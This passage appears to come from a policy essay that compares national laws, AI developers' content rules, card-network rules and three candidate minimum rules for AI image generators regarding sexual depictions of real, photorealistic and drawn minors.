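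Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that national law can supply a "without right" defence to the ban on CSAM systems. This defence might protect authorised testing, though that could vary between member states. Nobody yet knows which safety measures regulators will consider reasonable. If regulators interpret CSAM in line with the directive, a company that knowingly let its generator produce photorealistic images of invented children would find it very hard to defend itself.

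### Two tools that police and hotlines share

INTERPOL's Baseline list works because it includes only images that almost any country would prosecute people for, all of them showing real, young children. When a file matches the list, a company's staff can block and report it without having to consider the child's age, the picture's artistic merit or the law of the user's country.

Developers can use the list to check training data and uploaded images, but it is almost useless for checking new outputs.

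INHOPE's shared classification scheme leaves the differences between national laws in place. An analyst records features such as how old the person looks, what the image shows, and whether it is a photograph, a drawing or computer-made. Each country can then apply its own law to the same labels. If an analyst labels a picture as an explicit drawing of a character who looks about 15, a Canadian hotline could treat it as illegal and a Japanese one could close the case, without a second person having to look at the picture.

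A company could use similar labels to apply different rules in different countries and to re-sort its files when a law changes. But some legal tests, such as obscenity in England and offensiveness in Australia, cannot be reduced to labels. An analyst also usually cannot tell from a cartoon alone whether an artist made it from a photograph.

### What the companies' own rules cover

The large American developers mostly ignore national differences in their rules. The table describes their 2025 policies alongside those of pixiv, a Japanese site where artists share illustrations. Companies revise these policies often.

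| Service | Invented or drawn minors | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans AI-generated CSAM and sexual role-play involving minors, without singling out drawings | None stated |
| Google | Bans content related to child sexual abuse, without singling out drawings | None stated |
| Anthropic | Bans sexualising minors, including in fiction | None; a minor is anyone under 18, whatever local law says |
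| xAI | Bans sexualising children, without singling out drawings | None stated, though from January 2026 it blocked some images of real people only where they were illegal |
| Midjourney | Bans adult content altogether | None stated |
| pixiv | Allows many sexual drawings of invented characters, with an adult rating | Stricter for users in the United States and the United Kingdom since 2024 |

Midjourney's rule is the easiest to apply because a reviewer who sees an explicit picture doesn't have to guess the character's age. But it also excludes a lot of lawful adult art. Pixiv shows that a company can vary its rules by country, but its position is simpler than a generator's because it hosts pictures that other people have drawn and can hide them from some users, whereas a generator makes the picture itself.

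The rules that do not mention drawings are ambiguous. "Sexualising children" could mean only real children, or it could include cartoons, and a user in Osaka may reasonably read it differently from a moderator in California. The companies probably intend the wider meaning. If so, they could make that clear by adding one sentence.

A written rule is also weak evidence of what a service does. xAI already banned the sexualisation of children when Grok produced the images that caused the scandal.

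### Card networks and Japanese platforms

Payment companies have spread a stricter rule to Japan without any change in Japanese law. Mastercard forbids merchants to sell images that are patently offensive and lack serious artistic value, and gives the sexual exploitation of a minor as an example. The rule does not say that the minor must be real. Its wording closely resembles the American obscenity test, but no jury decides whether a work has value. A shop that breaks the rule risks losing the ability to accept card payments.

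In late 2022 pixiv told sellers in its shops to stop offering work on several themes, including the sexual exploitation of minors, and cited the card companies' rules. In spring 2024 DLsite, a large Japanese shop for self-published comics and games, renamed some category tags after card companies objected. It stopped accepting Visa and Mastercard soon after. Most of this material was legal to sell in Japan.

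Platforms attribute these decisions to the card companies. But Ken Akamatsu, a manga artist and member of Japan's upper house, visited Visa in the United States in 2024 and reported that the company denied requiring bans on particular legal works. Both accounts could be true, because banks and payment processors operate between card networks and shops, and may apply a network's vague rule more strictly than the network intended.

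The card networks can fairly say that a private company may choose its customers, and that they would face criticism and possibly lawsuits if they processed payments for illegal images. Artists complain that two networks handle so much of the world's card spending that their preferences work like law. An artist whose comic disappears from a shop often cannot find out which rule it broke or whom to ask for a review. An AI company that sets a worldwide rule will meet the same complaint, which it could partly answer by publishing the rule, giving reasons for refusals and letting customers appeal.

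### Three candidate floors

The table compares three possible minimum rules. For invented characters, each is assumed to cover only sexually explicit pictures, which excludes most medical illustrations and sex education. The rule should be broader for real children, because many of the Grok requests were for pictures of people in bikinis or underwear, and such pictures can humiliate a child even if they are not explicit.

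| | Real children only | Real children plus anything photorealistic | Any apparent minor, drawn or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure | High in the UK, Canada, Australia and the EU | Moderate, mainly from drawings in Canada and Australia | Lowest |
| Enforcement | Needs evidence from outside the picture | Needs a judgement about realism, but on the images classifiers handle best | Needs no judgement about realism, but must judge the age of drawn characters |
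| Lawful work blocked | Very little | Some realistic images of youthful-looking adults | Much more, especially anime |
| Legitimacy where the law allows more | Strong | Fairly strong | Weak, especially in Japan |

#### Real children only

This rule would ban sexual images, in any style, that show an identifiable child or were made from a picture of one. It would have blocked the deepfakes made from school photographs in Nagoya and the cartoons that Hugh Nelson sold.

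Its supporters can argue it has the best claim to be universal. All five countries punish people who share such images, and even Japan's argument for the UN opt-out rests on the premise that real children have rights the law must protect. The rule doesn't depend on a disputed theory about how fiction affects readers, and a company that adopted it would not be imposing one country's morals on another. It would also barely restrict artists.

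The company often cannot tell when the rule applies. Even its records of uploads and requests may not help if the user has trained a model on pictures of a particular child.

The legal objection is even more serious, because a company that followed only this rule would send customers in Britain, Canada and Australia photorealistic images that are criminal there. It would probably also break the AI Act. The rule correctly identifies the worst images, but a generator cannot safely rely on it alone in most of the countries discussed here.

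#### Real children plus anything photorealistic

If the minimum rule also covers photorealistic images, a company doesn't need to find out whether the child shown is real. It only has to judge whether the picture is explicit, passes for a photograph and shows someone who looks under 18. It can still get these judgements wrong, but most classifiers were trained mainly on photographs. It can also treat doubtful cases, such as a highly polished computer rendering, as photographs.

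A ban on realistic sexual images has more support in national law than any other rule that covers invented children. Nearly all the countries in Kuo and Raidma's survey ban such images of minors. Some governments that want to be able to permit other material still accept the Budapest Convention's clause on realistic images. Denmark and Switzerland opted out of the clause on people who appear to be minors but not this one, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Realistic images can also hinder investigations wherever the user lives, because a file made legally in Tokyo can waste the time of police in Toronto.

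Defenders of free expression can reply that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected very similar reasoning in 2002. The majority feared that the ban would reach serious films about teenage sexuality, and it mentioned *Romeo and Juliet*. That is a good argument against prison sentences but a weaker one against a company's refusal to make one kind of picture, particularly if the rule covers only explicit images, since a director can tell the same story without them. Adults who want realistic pictures of adults and happen to get a young-looking face have the best complaint, but they can usually ask for someone visibly older.

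Child-protection groups may object from the other side that the argument about grooming applies to cartoons too. But refusing to generate new drawings would do little about grooming while offenders can find existing ones so easily.

A larger practical difficulty is that a company that chose this minimum rule would still need a stricter one for drawings in countries such as Canada and Australia, so it would face the problems of varying its rules by location.

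#### Any sexual depiction of an apparent minor

A company that bans every explicit picture of a character who looks under 18 can mostly ignore location, so it has to make two judgements about each picture instead of three. If each judgement is right 95% of the time, as assumed earlier, the company would get both right for about 90% of pictures, compared with 86% for all three. Most of the large American services already seem to apply something close to this rule.

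One can reasonably argue that the rule takes nothing important from anyone. Artists in Japan could still draw what Japanese law allows, by hand or with other software. A company does not have to offer its customers every legal picture, and few people would want their employer's servers to produce these. Any staff in Australia or Canada would also have less reason to fear prosecution.

The arithmetic above understates the rule's errors, however, because apparent age is especially hard to judge in anime. Those errors would mainly affect artists who work in one national style, so the rule is less neutral than it sounds. The rule could also block an explicit panel from a survivor's graphic memoir, or a crude parody like the ones in *McEwen*.

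Blocking only characters who plainly look like children would reduce these errors but increase a company's legal risk. The filter would allow sexual images of some characters who look 16 or 17, which are illegal in Canada and can be illegal in Australia.

Legitimacy is the harder problem. Japan's parliament considered drawings in 2014 and chose to leave them out. Japanese customers can go elsewhere if one foreign company refuses to make them, but if every large generator refuses and both main card networks block payments, adults in Japan keep a legal freedom that they have few ways to use, and nobody they elected made that decision. The ChildFund Japan survey, in which most respondents favoured regulation, weakens this objection a little, but a charity's poll doesn't have the authority of legislation. The research on drawings is also too thin for a company to claim that the evidence requires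 it to refuse.

#### Which floor a company can defend

For a hosted service, the minimum rule covering real children and anything photorealistic has the strongest case for applying everywhere. The main reasons for it hold even in countries with looser laws, and most governments already accept its result. A rule on drawings is better described as compliance with Canadian and Australian law, or as the company's own preference. The company may well apply that rule worldwide because doing so is cheaper and safer, but it should then give those reasons openly and not claim an international agreement that the treaties do not contain.

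Developers who publish their models' weights have less choice, because after release they cannot vary the rule by country or rely on filters. It is also hard to build the distinction between photographs and drawings into the model, since a model that can draw an explicit picture of a childlike character may well be able to render it realistically. These developers therefore have to decide before release whether a model that anyone can download should learn to produce explicit images at all, realistic or not.
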